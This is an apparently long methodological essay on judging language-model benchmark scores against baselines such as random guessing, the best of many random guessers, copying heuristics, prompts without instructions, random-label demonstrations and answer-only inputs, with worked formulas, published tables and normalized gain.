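$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The standard deviation of a random guesser's accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the probability of guessing an item correctly and $n$ is the number of items. For 100 items with two labels, this is 5 points, and a random guesser scores between 45% and 55% nearly three-quarters of the time. For 1,000 items, the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

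*ViSTA* (2026), a paper on models that read patients' measurements over time, includes a majority baseline that always gives the answer letter most common in a category's training questions. Because the options are in random order, the most common letter is almost useless for predicting the answer, and the baseline's expected score is close to 25%. It scored between 21% and 30.5% in categories of 200 questions each. The standard deviation for 200 four-option questions is 3.1 points, so luck accounts for the whole range.

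To judge a particular score one can compute its *tail probability*, the chance that a random guesser does at least as well. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ items this is

$$p_{\text{standard}} = 1 - F(na - 1)$$

where $F(k)$ is the probability of at most $k$ correct answers. On 100 two-label items, a guesser reaches 57% or more with probability 0.097 and 60% or more with probability 0.028. A model with 57% on such a test may well be guessing. One with 60% probably isn't, provided that this was the only score anyone looked at.

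The small leads of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the non-English tasks, 1.0 and 2.5 points, may be due to luck. Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues estimated the two models' English scores from 20 items per task. If they did the same for the 35 non-English tasks, each score is based on 700 items and has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

The same calculation works for a single question asked several times. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) looks for legal exam questions that a model can answer from the four options alone. It withholds the question, shuffles the options eight times and rejects the item if the model picks the correct option five times or more, which a guesser does with probability 0.027. By chance, the model should have answered fewer than one item in the collection correctly all eight times, but it did so for 1,419. The eight trials aren't fully independent,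 because the same order sometimes comes up twice, but correcting for this barely changed the expected number.

### The best of many guessers

Researchers usually try many prompts, perhaps ten or two hundred, with different wordings or demonstrations, and report the best score. Yauney and Mimno argue that this score should be compared with the best score from the same number of random guessers, which they call the maximum random baseline.

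Take $t$ guessers who answer the same $n$ items independently. The best of them has at most $k$ correct answers only if all of them do, and the probability of that is $F(k)^t$. The probability that the best has exactly $k$ is therefore $F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t$, and the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

$$E[\text{acc}_{\max}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left(F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right)$$

with $F(-1) = 0$. For $t = 1$ this is the ordinary baseline $1/m$. For 100 two-label items and ten guessers, Yauney and Mimno give 0.575, and working through the formula gives 0.577. The bar rises by more than seven points after only ten prompts. More items bring it down again, as these values for two labels show.

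| Items | 1 guesser | Best of 10 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The tail probability changes accordingly:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - F(na - 1)^t$$

A single random guesser scores at least 60% on 100 items with probability 0.028. With ten guessers, the probability that at least one reaches that score is 0.25, and with 200, at least one almost certainly will.

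To find out how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about 7 billion parameters, three base models and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each, on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied and often difficult tests. They used at most 200 items per task and compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which made the setting harder. For each model and task they tried 200 choices of demonstrations, with one, two or four demonstrations in the prompt, for a total of 288 experiments. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it fell below the maximum random baseline. With uncompressed models the share was 16%.

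Five of the 16 tasks, including recognizing logical fallacies, identifying a language and naming a film from emojis, account for 51 of the 56 cases. On eight tasks, the two baselines always led to the same conclusion. The stronger baseline makes a difference only where a model is close to chance.

They next tested whether the maximum random baseline helps predict performance on new items. They randomly split each task 100 times into a validation set, with three quarters of the items, and a test set. Each time, they picked the best of 200 prompts on the validation set and checked whether it also beat $1/m$ on the test set. They used the baseline for a single random guesser there because each selected prompt runs on the test set only once. The selected prompt beat $1/m$ 73% of the time. This rose to 81% when its validation score was above the ordinary baseline and 92% when it was above the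 maximum random baseline.

Yauney and Mimno therefore recommend not evaluating on the test set if the best prompt doesn't beat the maximum random baseline on the validation set. But this stronger baseline rejected 21% of the prompts that would have beaten chance on the test set, while the ordinary one rejected only 2%. Counting prompts wrongly accepted as well as those wrongly rejected, the ordinary baseline made slightly more correct predictions (82% against 79%).

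The stronger baseline also adds no new information about a given task. For the same number of items and options, both baselines rank scores in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. Within single tasks, the stronger baseline separated good prompts from lucky ones better on five tasks, worse on six and equally well on three. Its advantage is that it bases a stricter threshold on the number of prompts tried, so researchers don't have to choose one by intuition.

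Yauney and Mimno also reanalyzed published results. One earlier study had tested 320 prompt formats for Llama-2-70b, a larger Meta model, on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with 1,000 items each. The best format beat the ordinary baseline on 51 tasks and the maximum random baseline on 46. So on five tasks, the best format beat the ordinary baseline but was not clearly better than lucky guessing. In another study, which used ten paraphrases of each instruction, the share of results that failed to beat the maximum random baseline was 3.3% on one collection of tasks and 6.0% on another. These shares were low because the study used few prompts and the models scored well.

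Readers can run this check with Yauney and Mimno's installable package, but only if the paper reports $n$ and $t$. Of 20 randomly sampled 2023 conference papers on prompting with demonstrations, six reported using several prompts and three said they reported the best score. Only one of those three stated how many times the validation set had been used.

### Prompts are not independent guessers

The formula assumes that the $t$ guessers are independent. But 200 prompts for the same model are not independent, because many of them lead to the same answers on the same items. If they all produced identical answers, trying 200 would be no better than trying one, and the right baseline would be $1/m$. The maximum random baseline is therefore usually too strict for similar prompts, by an amount that depends on how similar they are.

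Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, account for the similarity between prompts. They tested 36 alternatives to a starting prompt for detecting toxic comments and measured accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst. They then drew 4,000 new samples from the test items, each time using the same sample for all prompts. From each prompt's gain in a sample they subtracted its gain on the original test items, which leaves only the noise. The largest remainder in each sample averaged 2.7 points. The best prompt had actually gained 1.9 points, less than chance alone would give the best of 36. On MultiNLI, an entailment dataset, the best gain passed the same test.

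Unlike Yauney and Mimno's, their comparison tests whether any prompt is better than the starting prompt, which may itself be far above chance. This is often the more useful test for a capable model in 2026. The models in Yauney and Mimno's main experiment were small and compressed, whereas there is no need to test whether a model that gets 90% on a two-label task is guessing.

The formula also doesn't account for uneven labels. It takes the best of many uniform guessers, but a search can also find a prompt that makes the model repeat the majority label. On 100 items split 70/30, that prompt would score 70% without using the input, compared with 64% for the best of 200 guessers. Xu and Chen's searched configurations came close to repeating the majority label, so a prompt search on uneven data needs the majority baseline as well. The formula also covers only accuracy. Yauney and Mimno leave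 F1 and other metrics to later work, and the binomial distribution does not apply to ROUGE-L, where a wrong label can receive half a point.

Guessing is also a problem when a model may try each item several times and needs only one right answer. The guesser then gets several tries per item too, and should make a different guess each time. With four labels, three different guesses include the right one 75% of the time. *Keep Guessing?* (2025) extends this to mathematics and factual questions, which have no label list, by trying the most common answers from the training set in order of frequency. This method did better than some language models' own repeated attempts.

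## Removing the instruction and keeping the demonstrations

The no-definition baseline, unlike copying and guessing, runs the model itself, and its score shows how far the model can get by imitating worked examples. Wang and colleagues use one layout for every prompt, with the definition first, then the demonstrations, then the new input. Here is a prompt in that layout for their word-analogy task, with a shortened definition and an invented second demonstration:

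```
Definition: Each item pairs an action with its tool and then
names another action. Replace the question mark with a tool
for that other action.
```

Positive Example 1
  input: eat: fork. cook:?
  output: pan

Positive Example 2
  input: write: pen. sweep:?
  output: broom

Now complete the following example
  input: cut: knife. wash:?
  output:
```

Deleting the definition leaves this:

```
Positive Example 1
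  input: eat: fork. cook:?
  output: pan

Positive Example 2
  input: write: pen. sweep:?
  output: broom

Now complete the following example
  input: cut: knife. wash:?
  output:
```

Most people could still answer "soap" without the definition. The demonstrations show that the answer is one word naming a tool, which is nearly everything the definition explains.

On other tasks, the definition resolves an ambiguity in the demonstrations. In the entailment task, one demonstration pairs "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" with the same headline minus "No" and "Yet", and the label is "0". Under the definition, "0" means that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Without the definition, "0" could just as well mean that the sentences contradict each other. These two meanings lead to different answers for the pair about Aristide, where the first sentence neither supports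 nor rules out the murder.

Keeping the demonstrations therefore still gives the model part of the task instruction, because they reveal the form of the answer, some or all of the labels and often the task itself. The gap between the scores with and without the definition measures only what the definition adds to the demonstrations, not how useful it would be alone. A model that could do a task equally well from either source would show no gap, even if it made good use of definitions when it had no demonstrations.

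### Deleting at test time or retraining

One way to run this comparison is to delete the definition from a finished model's test prompts. This requires no further training, but a drop in score could come either from losing the information in the definition or from a prompt format that the model may never have been trained on. The other way is to train a second model on prompts without definitions and test it on the same kind of prompt, as Yin and colleagues did for their no-definition baseline. Each model is then tested on the format it was trained on.

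Wang and colleagues ran both comparisons on the 3-billion-parameter version of T5. They trained a separate model for each of ten prompt types and tested every model on all ten. These are the average ROUGE-L scores on the English test tasks when the training and test prompts match:

| Demonstrations | Without definition | With definition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43.9 | 52.4 | 8.5 |
| Two | 49.3 | 54.3 | 5.0 |
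| Four | 49.8 | 53.5 | 3.7 |

The definition helps in every row, but it helps less as the number of demonstrations increases. A definition with one demonstration beats four demonstrations without a definition by 2.6 points. Tasks in the benchmark have 2.8 correct demonstrations on average, so many prompts in the last row must contain fewer than four. This may be one reason why going from two to four made so little difference.

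The shrinking gain roughly fits a theoretical result in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026). Under certain assumptions, a model's sensitivity to the wording around the demonstrations decays exponentially as their number grows, because the demonstrations identify the task by themselves. But if each extra demonstration cut the gain by the same factor as the second did, the gain with four would be about 1.7 points, less than half the measured 3.7. The theorem applies to large numbers of demonstrations, and three scores from a table without error bars can't test it.

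Wang and colleagues also trained a model with neither the definition nor demonstrations, only a short string naming the dataset and task category. It scored 21.2. Over that baseline, the definition alone adds 23.8 points, two demonstrations alone add 28.1, and both together add 33.1. So two demonstrations also supply about 19 of the 24 points that the definition adds alone. The 5.0 in the table is only what the definition adds on top of the demonstrations, not its full effect.

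The scores for mismatched prompts show how much an unfamiliar layout can matter. Each row here is one trained model, and each column is a kind of test prompt:

| Trained on | Definition only | Two demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two demonstrations | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained on definitions alone scores 36.4 when given only two demonstrations. A model trained on such prompts scores 49.3, so the demonstrations contain enough information for another 12.9 points. When models are tested on the kind of prompt they were trained on, demonstrations are more useful than definitions (49.3 against 45.0), but a reader who saw only the 36.4 might conclude that they are much less useful. The model trained on demonstrations scores 22.4 when given only a definition, which is below the 28.5 for copying the output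 of a random demonstration.

The model trained on both definitions and demonstrations hardly has this problem. Deleting the definition at test time lowers its score from 54.3 to 49.0, a drop of 5.3 points, compared with 5.0 points when the model is retrained without definitions. Deleting the definition without retraining therefore works here, presumably because the model learned to use demonstrations during training and still has them at test time. Wang and colleagues found the same robustness in their other models trained on definitions together with demonstrations.

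A prompt unlike those used in fine-tuning can also help. Adding a definition at test time raised the score of the model trained on two demonstrations by 3.0 points, although its fine-tuning data contained no definitions.

The two designs measure different things, even when their numbers agree. Deleting the definition at test time shows how much a particular model depends on it. Retraining without definitions shows how much they help a model that has been able to adapt to their absence, and such a model may have become better at using demonstrations. Outsiders can usually run only the first test on a commercial model. Its training prompts probably varied so much that a missing definition is not unusual, but without a retrained model, there is no score comparable to the 49.3 to check the result against.

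Replacing the removed instruction with a different one doesn't solve the problem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) analyses instructions that never appeared with the task in pretraining and finds that their effect competes with the evidence from the demonstrations. A prompt with such an instruction could therefore score lower than one with no instruction.

### Demonstrations with random labels

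A model that does well without a definition has not necessarily learned the task from the demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving models 16 demonstrations and replacing each label with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. The model still had to answer a new item correctly, unlike in the random-label baseline, where the prediction itself is random.

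Min and colleagues tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. They concluded that the models got little from the pairing of inputs with labels and relied mostly on what they had learned in pretraining.

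They then looked for the parts of a demonstration that did matter, using five classification and four multiple-choice datasets:

- **Input text.** Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another source cost between 3 and 16 points in most settings.
- **Label space.** Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. It cost at most 2 points under a reversed method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable.
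- **Format.** Showing only the inputs or only the labels did about as well as showing no demonstrations, or worse.

In this experiment the program chose among the permitted labels by their probabilities, so no model could lose points by writing an invalid answer. Super-NaturalInstructions scores free text, so its demonstrations also show which answers are valid.

MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained further on many tasks presented through demonstrations, resembles the models that Wang and colleagues trained without definitions. Random labels lowered its score by less than one point. On classification, with one scoring method, it kept 95% of its gain from demonstrations when they consisted of random sentences with random labels. Min and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to use the easiest parts of a demonstration and ignore the rest. If so, much of a no-definition model's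 score may come from the format and the labels.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its small losses suggest. In a two-label task, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than without demonstrations. Some of the models were close to random guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. The losses also varied widely around the averages. On a dataset of financial news, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels.

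Later work narrowed the finding further. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels did much more damage when the demonstrations closely resembled the test input. They call this the copying effect. When one demonstration was identical to the test input, GPT-J gave that demonstration's label 91% of the time if the label was correct and 74% of the time if it was wrong. In Super-NaturalInstructions the demonstrations are fixed for each task, so close matches with a test input should be rare.

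Reversing the labels consistently, so that "yes" means no, tests whether a model can learn a rule from the demonstrations that contradicts its prior knowledge. Studies of this conflict. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models struggle severely with reversed labels when they have only the demonstrations, and do much better after fine-tuning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't learn reversed labels on tasks such as sentiment and entailment. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned them on tasks such as recognizing hate speech. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. In all three papers, the labels in the prompt matter more when they disagree with the answer the model would otherwise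 have given.

Missing labels may also matter. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) examines what information models discard internally when they process demonstrations. When some labels were absent, models discarded more and accuracy fell. The paper attributes this to fewer labels specifying a narrower task. Two demonstrations cannot show all the labels of a three-label task, but a definition that lists all three would supply any that are missing.

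### Empty instructions and missing task descriptions

Some studies of how to write prompts include an empty instruction. *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared one with six ways of choosing an instruction, including curated human-written instructions and automatic search. The comparison covered nine tasks and 13 models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, most of them not instruction-tuned.

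With demonstrations in the prompt, the empty instruction had the best average on four of the nine tasks, more than any other method. Without demonstrations, the curated instructions were best on six. The differences between methods also shrank with demonstrations, so the empty instruction's lead was often very small. Ajith and colleagues measure each method by the percentage by which its accuracy is above or below the average of all methods. For the models with at least 6 billion parameters, the best and worst methods on open question answering were 25.9 percentage points apart on this measure without demonstrations and 1.1 apart with them.

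This seems to contradict the Super-NaturalInstructions result, where adding a definition to two demonstrations raised scores by 5.0 points. Training probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained their models on hundreds of tasks with definitions, whereas a model without such training may benefit little from an instruction, or do worse with one. The instructions also differ, because definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions are long and meant to be complete. *InstructEval* covers models from 2023 and earlier, so its advice to leave out the instruction when demonstrations are available should be tested again before it is applied to current models.

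Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, ran a more recent test on models that take audio as well as text. They gave five open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer current, one to eight demonstrations of tasks such as transcribing speech and recognizing a speaker's emotion or gender. They first removed the rule about the format of the answer, such as writing it in capitals, from the prompts. Then they removed the task description too, which left only recordings and correctly formatted answers.

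Removing the format rule made models follow the format less often. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini followed the format in 99.9% of answers with the full text and 81.1% without the rule. Removing the task description as well raised this to 85.8%. Most of the other models also followed the format at least as well after this second removal as before it, perhaps because varied wordings of the task had made the format harder to follow.

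Task performance, by contrast, stayed about the same without the format rule and generally got worse without the task description, even with several demonstrations. A score that counted only correct format would have made deleting the task description look like an improvement.

Performance stayed close to its earlier level only when the demonstrations included written-out reasoning. Piao and colleagues explain that the reasoning puts the task into words. The model could therefore recover the task description from the answers, so the prompt still contained instructions in effect, even with the description removed from its usual place.

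They also shuffled the labels among the demonstrations for two of the open models. Performance stayed about the same on emotion recognition, which has four possible labels, but got clearly worse on transcription. The emotion result agrees with what Min and colleagues found for tasks with a short label list. The transcription result shows a limit to their finding, since a model can't learn a list of permitted answers from wrong transcripts. All of these changes were made at test time, so the unfamiliar prompts may have caused part of the losses.

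### Removal without demonstrations

Deleting the instruction should lower performance more when the prompt has no demonstrations, unless the task is clear from the input. In *WikiIns*, Chen, Li and Wan (2023) built a dataset in which every item has its own edit instruction. For example, given the instruction that the Apple USB modem is no longer a current model, the correct edit removes the modem from a list of products. They trained a small T5 model on 4,060 such items and then trained it again without the instructions.

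| | Exact match | SARI | BLEU | Word-edit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0.0 | 50.3 | 89.9 | 0.0 |
| Trained without instructions | 9.2 | 53.7 | 89.1 | 13.3 |
| Trained with instructions | 30.8 | 68.4 | 90.9 | 31.9 |

Removing the instruction lowers every score, but how much depends heavily on the metric. Exact match falls by more than two thirds, while BLEU falls by only 1.8 points. The model without instructions still scores lower on BLEU than copying the input does. Because the median edit is one word, a small loss on an overlap metric is poor evidence that a model ignored its instructions.

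Chen and colleagues report a SARI of 50.3 for copying the input. A copy could score at most 33.3 if 0/0 counted as 0, so their program evidently didn't count it that way, and their SARI scores are comparable only with each other.

The model without instructions still gets 9.2% of the sentences exactly right. Many of the items are corrections of spelling or grammar, and a misspelled word is enough to show that it should be corrected. The 9.2% is the part of the score that a model can get from the input alone, and for this dataset it is a better lower bound than the score of 0 from copying the input.

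*The Atomic Instruction Gap* removes a much simpler instruction. Its prompts are multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, preceded by a request to pick the correct option and reply with only its label. An answer counts only if it is exactly the right label. One experiment deletes the request. The other keeps it and deletes the option texts, which leaves only bare labels. The models are open ones, compressed to 4-bit precision and tested without demonstrations or retraining. These are averages over 17 of them:

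| Option labels | Change when the request is removed | Accuracy when the option texts are removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −5.7 | 13.9% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.9 | 23.3% |
| I, II, III, IV | −10.8 | 13.0% |

Removing the request probably lowers scores more by changing the form of the answer than by obscuring the task. A question with four options is recognizable without a request to choose one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 32.5 points with letters and only 1.2 with numerals on the same questions, so it must still have been able to answer them. It more likely wrote something other than a bare letter, which scores zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 14.6 points with letters without the request, which is hard to explain if the request helped it identify the task.

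In the second experiment, the models cannot know the correct answer. A model that always wrote a permitted label would score about 25% on average, but the results with letters and Roman numerals are far lower. The cause can be roughly checked on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. With the option texts present, the models wrote a permitted letter in 51% of their answers. If they did so equally often without the texts and chose blindly, they would score about 5%, half of what is expected from guessing. The measured average was 4.9%. Such below-chance scores suggest invalid answers and don't measure how well the models know the subject.

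Adding three demonstrations to the full prompts did not reliably fix this. On MMLU-Pro, average accuracy rose by 3.1 points with letters and 3.3 with Roman numerals, but fell by 0.2 with ordinary numerals. None of these changes was statistically significant.

Replacing an instruction with a generic one keeps the layout of the prompt familiar. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) tested search models, which rank documents for a query, by replacing each task's own instruction with a general request to find relevant documents. The average quality of the top ten results fell for two of the model families the study examined. Every model got worse at finding legal answers and mathematical theorems, but every model got better at finding clinical trials. Average performance can therefore fall even when the specific instruction was making results worse on some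 tasks.

### Removing the question instead

Answer-only baselines leave out the question and keep the options. Like the check on legal exam questions, they test whether a model can solve an item without the input the item is supposed to be about. They don't test whether the model uses its instructions.

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) applied an answer-only baseline to four benchmarks of everyday knowledge, using Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The standard evaluation scores each answer option by its average log-probability per token as a continuation of the question, then picks the option with the highest score. The baseline does the same without the question, so it picks whichever option is the most probable text on its own.

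| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 |

On PIQA, which asks how to do practical tasks, Gopher beats random guessing by 30.5 points, and it still beats it by 23.2 when given only the answer options and not the task. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, the options alone make it barely better than random guessing, so random guessing is a fair lower bound there but far too low for PIQA.

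The lower bound also rises with model size. HellaSwag asks for the right ending to a short story. Given only the possible endings, a 44-million-parameter model scored 25.8, about the same as guessing, and Gopher scored 57.0. One model's answer-only score therefore can't serve as the baseline for a larger model. On PIQA, going from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters raised the full score by 3.1 points and the answer-only score by 3.2, so the larger model's higher full score isn't evidence that it used the question better.

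## Judging a model's gain against the baselines together

Copying, guessing and imitation can each account for a different part of a score, so the size of a model's gain depends on the baseline. Yin and colleagues put several baselines in one table. One of them, the *combined heuristic*, averages the scores from copying the input on generation tasks and choosing random labels on classification tasks. The table also gives scores for models trained with full definitions, without definitions, with shuffled definitions, and with short metadata (category, type of reasoning, domain and label list) in place of the definition. All four versions kept the two demonstrations.

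Super-NaturalInstructions has no official development set, so Yin and colleagues held out 76 of the 757 English training tasks. They used 100 examples per task, trained every version with three random seeds and averaged the results. The models were BART-Large and two sizes of T5, T5-Large with 770 million parameters and T5-XL with 3 billion. These are the ROUGE-L scores on the held-out tasks:

| | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL |
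|---|---|---|---|
| Combined heuristic | 39.22 | 39.22 | 39.22 |
| No definition | 38.63 | 43.56 | 44.26 |
| Shuffled definition | 39.73 | 45.25 | 48.57 |
| Metadata and label list | 40.48 | 46.79 | 53.21 |
| Full definition | 40.17 | 47.55 | 53.63 |

With full definitions, T5-XL beats the combined heuristic by 14.41 points. The no-definition score divides this lead into two parts. If $s_{\text{full}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$ are the scores with and without the definition and $b$ is the heuristic's score, then

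$$s_{\text{full}} - b = (s_{\text{no}} - b) + (s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{no}})$$

Without the definition, T5-XL scores 5.04 points above the heuristic, T5-Large scores 4.34 above it, and BART-Large scores 0.59 below it. Adding the definition raises T5-XL's score by 9.37 points, T5-Large's by 3.99, and BART-Large's by 1.54, which puts BART-Large 0.95 above the heuristic.

The definition adds more for larger models. T5-XL scores 6.08 points higher than T5-Large with definitions but only 0.70 higher without them, so almost all of its advantage depends on the definition.

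### Classification and generation apart

The averages hide large differences between task types. Here each lead is the full-definition score minus the score for random labels (53.36) or for copying (28.94):

| | Classification: lead over random labels | Classification: gain from definition | Generation: lead over copying | Generation: gain from definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | −4.44 | 3.15 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
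| T5-Large | 6.84 | 6.68 | 9.40 | 1.89 |
| T5-XL | 17.46 | 15.18 | 12.23 | 5.18 |

BART-Large leads the combined heuristic by 0.95 overall. It scores lower than random guessing on classification tasks but makes up for this by beating copying on generation tasks. The scores imply that 32 of the 76 tasks were classification and 44 were generation. With the same average score on each type, BART-Large would have fallen below the combined heuristic if more than about 52% of the tasks had been classification.

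With demonstrations but no definitions, T5-Large scored 53.52 and T5-XL 55.64 on classification, about the same as random labels. Nearly all of their lead over that baseline therefore depends on the definition. On generation, T5-XL without definitions still scored 7.05 points above copying the input.

### What the models took from the definition

T5-XL gained 9.37 points from the full definitions, so it used something in them, but it may not have followed them as a person would. It gained almost as much, 8.95 points, from the short form, which gave better results than the full definition on classification (73.43 against 70.82) but worse results on generation (39.24 against 41.17). Shuffling the words in the definitions reduced T5-XL's gain by 5.06 points, to 4.31. Word order therefore affected T5-XL much more than BART-Large, which lost only 0.44 points.

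To find out which content mattered, Yin and colleagues sorted the text of every definition into eight kinds, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what the labels mean. They then removed some kinds and retrained the models. The changes are relative to the full definition, over all 76 tasks:

| Removed | Share of text removed | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
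| Extra details on input and output | 44% | −0.36 | +0.49 | −1.47 |
| All descriptions of the input | 33% | −0.42 | +2.46 | −2.02 |
| All label information | 20% | −3.18 | −3.97 | −9.78 |
| The whole definition | 100% | −1.54 | −3.99 | −9.37 |

Removing the label information, a fifth of the text, lowered performance about as much as removing all of it, or more. On classification tasks whose labels had not appeared in training, removing the list of labels lowered the score by 15.85 points, and removing the explanations of the labels lowered it by 6.09. Where the labels had appeared in training, removing the list made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered the score by 13.21 points. A model often trained on "Yes" and "No" can produce those labels without a list, but it still needs an explanation of what they mean in a new task.

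Removing label information from the definitions lowered T5-XL's score on generation tasks from 41.17 to 35.53, slightly below its score with no definitions (35.99), even though only classification definitions contain label information. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily explain such effects. The generation definitions were unchanged, so T5-XL must have learned something different in training, perhaps to rely less on definitions in general. The 5.18 points that definitions added on generation tasks may therefore come as much from this effect on training as from the text of the generation definitions.

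Yin and colleagues also wrote a program that deletes phrases from a definition as long as the model's score on 100 labelled examples doesn't fall. For T5-XL, the program kept 41% of the text, and the score on 100 other examples of each task rose from 50.3 to 53.1. This suggests that the model ignored or misread much of the definition. However, T5-XL had scored 53.63 with full definitions in the main experiment. That is 3.3 points above the 50.3 it scored with full definitions here, a larger difference than the 2.8-point gain from deleting phrases.

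### Why the combined heuristic beats both single ones

The combined heuristic scores 38.61 on the 119 official English test tasks. Wang and colleagues got lower scores, 14.2 by copying the input and 28.5 by copying a demonstration's answer, because they applied each method to every task, including tasks where it scores poorly.

The combined heuristic uses each method where it works, so its score should be close to the sum of the two methods' scores, 42.7. It loses the few points that copying the input earns on classification and that copying answers earns on generation. If random labels score the same as copied ones, which is roughly true when labels are balanced, the loss is about 4.1 points.

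The higher bound changes how some published results should be read. In *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reprinted the baseline scores of 14.2 and 28.5 beside the models' scores and concluded that copying without considering the definition is "far from enough". That is true of each method alone, but the 11-billion-parameter T0 scored 6.3 points below the two methods combined.

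Comparison with the baselines also shows how large an improvement is. Yin and colleagues rewrote definitions as three fields for input, action and output, and first trained the models to produce such fields from demonstrations. BART-Large rose from 40.70 to 44.89 on the official test tasks, a gain of about a tenth, but its lead over the baseline of 38.61 tripled, from 2.09 to 6.28. T5-XL's lead rose only from 15.47 to 17.51.

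### Normalized gain

A lead of ten points means more when only 20 points are available above the baseline than when 60 are. The *normalized gain* expresses the lead as a share of what was available. For a score $s$, a baseline $b$ and a ceiling $u$,

$$g = \frac{s - b}{u - b}$$

It is 0 at the baseline, 1 at the ceiling and negative below the baseline. For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 74.3 by training an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 1,000 labelled examples of each English test task. With the copied demonstration answer as the baseline, Tk-Instruct gets

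$$g = \frac{62.0 - 28.5}{74.3 - 28.5} = 0.73$$

and with the combined heuristic it gets

$$g = \frac{62.0 - 38.61}{74.3 - 38.61} = 0.66$$

| | ROUGE-L | $g$ with baseline 28.5 | $g$ with baseline 38.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion parameters | 62.0 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| T0 | 32.3 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 30.2 | 0.04 | −0.24 |

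The order of the models stays the same, but the stronger baseline removes a much larger share of the gain from weak models than from strong ones. GPT-3 loses half its gain, and T0's becomes negative.

Normalizing can also reverse a comparison between test sets. The multilingual Tk-Instruct scored 57.1 on the English tasks and 66.1 on the non-English ones. Copying a demonstration's answer scored 28.5 and 50.3, and the estimated ceilings were 74.3 and 94.0. The normalized gain is therefore 0.62 in English and 0.36 in the other languages, where the raw score was higher.

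The result also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling were a perfect score of 100, Tk-Instruct's gain over the combined heuristic would be 0.38, but that ceiling is not realistic for free text scored by ROUGE-L. A ceiling of 74.3 is more realistic, but it comes from one 2022 model, so a stronger model could exceed it and get a gain above 1.

Leaderboards use the same formula with simpler baselines. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes its use on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the baseline on a multiple-choice test with $m$ options is $1/m$ and the ceiling is a perfect score. A model that gets 60% with four options receives 46.67 out of 100. Scores below the baseline count as 0, which would turn T0's −0.18 into 0. This rule also raises the average score for random guessing, which on tests of 100 two-label items would be about 4 out of 100 instead of 0.

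Hugging Face sets the baseline at 0 for free-text tests such as mathematics problems, and *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on the languages of Spain and Latin America, does the same for all generation tasks. Zero is reasonable for exact match on mathematics answers but much too low for an overlap score on grammar correction, where copying the input can score 0.8 or more.

*Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of environments for AI systems meant to make discoveries, uses the formula but treats the baseline more carefully. It sets the floor at what a random guess or a default recipe would achieve and the ceiling at the best result known to be attainable. Its designers fix both when they build each problem, so nobody can pick a convenient baseline after seeing the scores.

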